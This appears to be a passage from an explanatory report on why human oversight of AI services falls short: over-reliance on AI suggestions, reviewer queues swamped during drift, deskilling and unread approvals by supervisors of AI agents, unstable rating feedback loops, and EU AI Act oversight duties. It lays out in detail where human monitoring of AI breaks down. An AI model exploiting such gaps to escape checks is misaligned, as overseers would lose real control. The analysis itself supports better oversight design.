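Seeing the AI's suggestions can also make people worse at catching its errors. In the study by Shi and colleagues, people working alone correctly answered 36.7% of the questions that one model got wrong. People who saw an assistant's three most likely answers got 20.6% right, even though the answers were in random order and without confidence scores. Shi and colleagues caution that their design can't prove that the assistance caused the drop.

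Jain and colleagues found that people trusted the AI too much when the assistant displayed a verdict and a confidence score. When it displayed only search results and quoted evidence, accuracy with routing rose from 89.3% to 91.3%. But as the workers became more practised, even the evidence stopped helping them, so a service would have to keep testing its interface.

### When too many cases arrive at once

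If the service now recognises and escalates the situation that arises once in 100,000 requests, it would pass on ten cases a day from a million requests. Someone who can review 200 cases a day would spend a twentieth of the day on them. If an unusual event raises the rate to one in 20, the service would pass on 50,000 cases a day and need 250 reviewers. With only one reviewer, a three-day event would leave a backlog of 149,400 cases, which would take more than two years of daily work to clear.

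Delays build up well before reviewers reach their limit. If cases arrive at random and some take much longer than others, a person who can review 200 cases in an eight-hour day will finish each one an average of about 5 minutes after it arrives when 100 arrive a day. The average rises to 48 minutes at 190 cases a day and to a full working day at 199. A team that looks slightly underused in normal times may therefore have little room for a surge.

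A service can respond by changing what it escalates. Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, model a service that switches at random between a normal state and a drift state, in which the AI makes costlier errors. Each case has a risk score s between 0 and 1. The best policy is to escalate a case when

c(s, θ) ≥ c<sub>h</sub> + ΔV

Here c(s, θ) is the expected cost of letting the AI decide in state θ, c<sub>h</sub> is the cost of a review, and ΔV is the cost of the extra delay that one more case adds to the queue.

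In the simulation, an AI decision on a case with score s carries a penalty of 50s² in the normal state and 100s² during drift, and a review carries a penalty of 2. If extra delay adds no penalty, the service should escalate cases scoring above 0.20 in normal times and above 0.14 during drift. If escalating one more case adds 10 to the delay penalty, the thresholds rise to 0.49 and 0.35. A busy service should therefore escalate less during drift than an idle one does in normal times, even though its AI's mistakes carry a larger penalty.

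The simulation compared three policies for a team of five reviewers.

| Policy | Average cost | Average queue | Severe error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | 58.4 | 0.2 | 40.9% |
| Threshold adjusts to the queue | 27.0 | 5.8 | 4.7% |
| Threshold adjusts to the queue and to drift | 26.1 | 6.1 | 2.5% |

Adjusting to the queue accounted for almost all of the saving. Adjusting to drift as well lowered the cost by only another 3.5%, but it nearly halved the rate of severe errors. The exact figures are uncertain, because the paper gives the team's capacity as 7.5 cases a minute, while five people handling the stated 1.2 each would manage only 6. The model also assumes that reviewers never make mistakes and that the service always detects when drift has begun. As the fraud example showed, a service that monitors only its inputs may be unable to detect it.

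No threshold can make up for a team that is far too small. Wang and Rachev prove that if cases needing human review for safety arrive faster, on average, than people can review them, the service must either let the queue grow without limit or lower its standard. *Learning When to Automate* derives a similar condition for a chatbot backed by one employee. Suppose one request arrives every minute, the chatbot solves 90% of them, and the employee needs five minutes for each of the rest. The employee is then busy half the time. If drift lowers the chatbot's success rate to 70%, the backlog grows by six requests an hour. The paper's policy learns the chatbot's ability while managing the queue, but it assumes that ability stays fixed.

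When the escalated cases share a cause, people can decide them together. One reviewer could check a random 200 of the 50,000 cases, which is enough to estimate the AI's error rate to within about seven percentage points. The reviewer could then set a rule for all of them or switch the service off. After the San Francisco blackout, Waymo made a similar fix that lets it tell its whole fleet about an outage. This approach fails if the cases look alike but need different answers.

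### Losing the skill to take over

People who rarely do a task themselves may do it badly when the AI fails. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation, because the more a machine can do, the less practice its operator gets for when it fails. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that the same applies to people who supervise AI agents. These supervisors also get repeated requests to approve an agent's next step, and many stop reading closely what they approve.

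In colonoscopy, AI can highlight possible growths on the doctor's screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied examinations done without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced such a system. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after.

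A fall of six percentage points is large for experienced doctors over such a short time. But the study was observational, so differences between the patients or in the doctors' workload may explain part of the fall. It also compares the doctors' performance with their own earlier performance, so it doesn't show that doctors and AI together did worse than either alone. The unassisted figure still matters for a service whose data may shift, because it indicates how well people would perform if they had to take over.

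Mitchell and colleagues recommend that organisations rotate supervisors, train them to recognise fatigue and maintain their knowledge of the underlying work. They also want developers to add pauses that make people think before approving something. They argue for these measures in a position paper and do not test them. Regular sessions without AI would be a direct way to preserve skill, though people would lose its help during those sessions. Airport security has long used software that adds images of fake weapons to X-rays of real luggage, which keeps screeners alert and measures how many threats they miss.

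### A loop that doesn't settle

Some services learn from a person's ratings, on the assumption that the person's preferences stay the same between rounds. Ou, Buschek and colleagues (2022), in *The Human in the Infinite Loop*, built one for 3D artists who need to simplify detailed computer models without spoiling their appearance. The system offers four simplified versions, the artist rates each from 1 to 5, and the system uses the ratings to produce four new versions. The ratings should rise until the artist is satisfied.

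Two professional artists used the system for three months. They went beyond the first round in 134 cases, and only 16 of these ended with a satisfactory result. In a laboratory study with 20 participants, 97 of 200 attempts succeeded within the limit of 11 rounds. Ou and colleagues tested 79 of the longer attempts for trends and found a significant rise in ratings in only four.

Much of the trouble seems to have come from the ratings. One artist gave two identical models a 4 and a 1 in the same round. He said he tended to give one model a terrible rating each time and sometimes changed his goal partway through. The other artist gave top marks to a wheel with a faulty back because he had seen it only from the front. The rater was in effect a source of concept drift, since the same input received different labels, and retraining on such labels fits an AI model to the rater's shifting judgments.

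Ou and colleagues suggest letting users save good results and return to them, highlighting what changed between rounds, and occasionally showing users an old version again to see whether they still rate it the same. They did not test these ideas. They also didn't compare the system with automatic simplification or the artists' usual manual work, so although the loop often failed, the study doesn't show that the artists would have been better off without it.

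### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Systems that detect financial fraud are exempt from the credit category. Under Article 14, developers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to

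- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for anomalies;
- stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse that output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

The first two duties require what people in the experiments found hardest. Participants in the study by Liu and colleagues did not reliably become more sceptical when a model met unfamiliar cases, and knowing about over-reliance doesn't necessarily prevent it. Mitchell and colleagues point out that rules of this kind rarely address whether an overseer can realistically meet them at every decision. *Cascade! Human in the loop shortcomings can increase the risk of failures* (Kennedy, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) cites research from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in which people gave correct oversight only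 about half the time, mainly because they put their organisation's goals first. The Act does address part of this problem by requiring organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Article 15 requires a high-risk system to be appropriately accurate and robust, and to perform consistently throughout its life. If the system continues to learn in use, its developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence its future inputs. This feedback loop arises in predictive policing and in retrained hospital models. The rule on feedback loops doesn't apply to a model that never learns after launch, but such a model must still perform consistently, and it may fail to do so once it is outdated.

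These duties are not yet in force. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them, as The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. EU data protection law already restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person.
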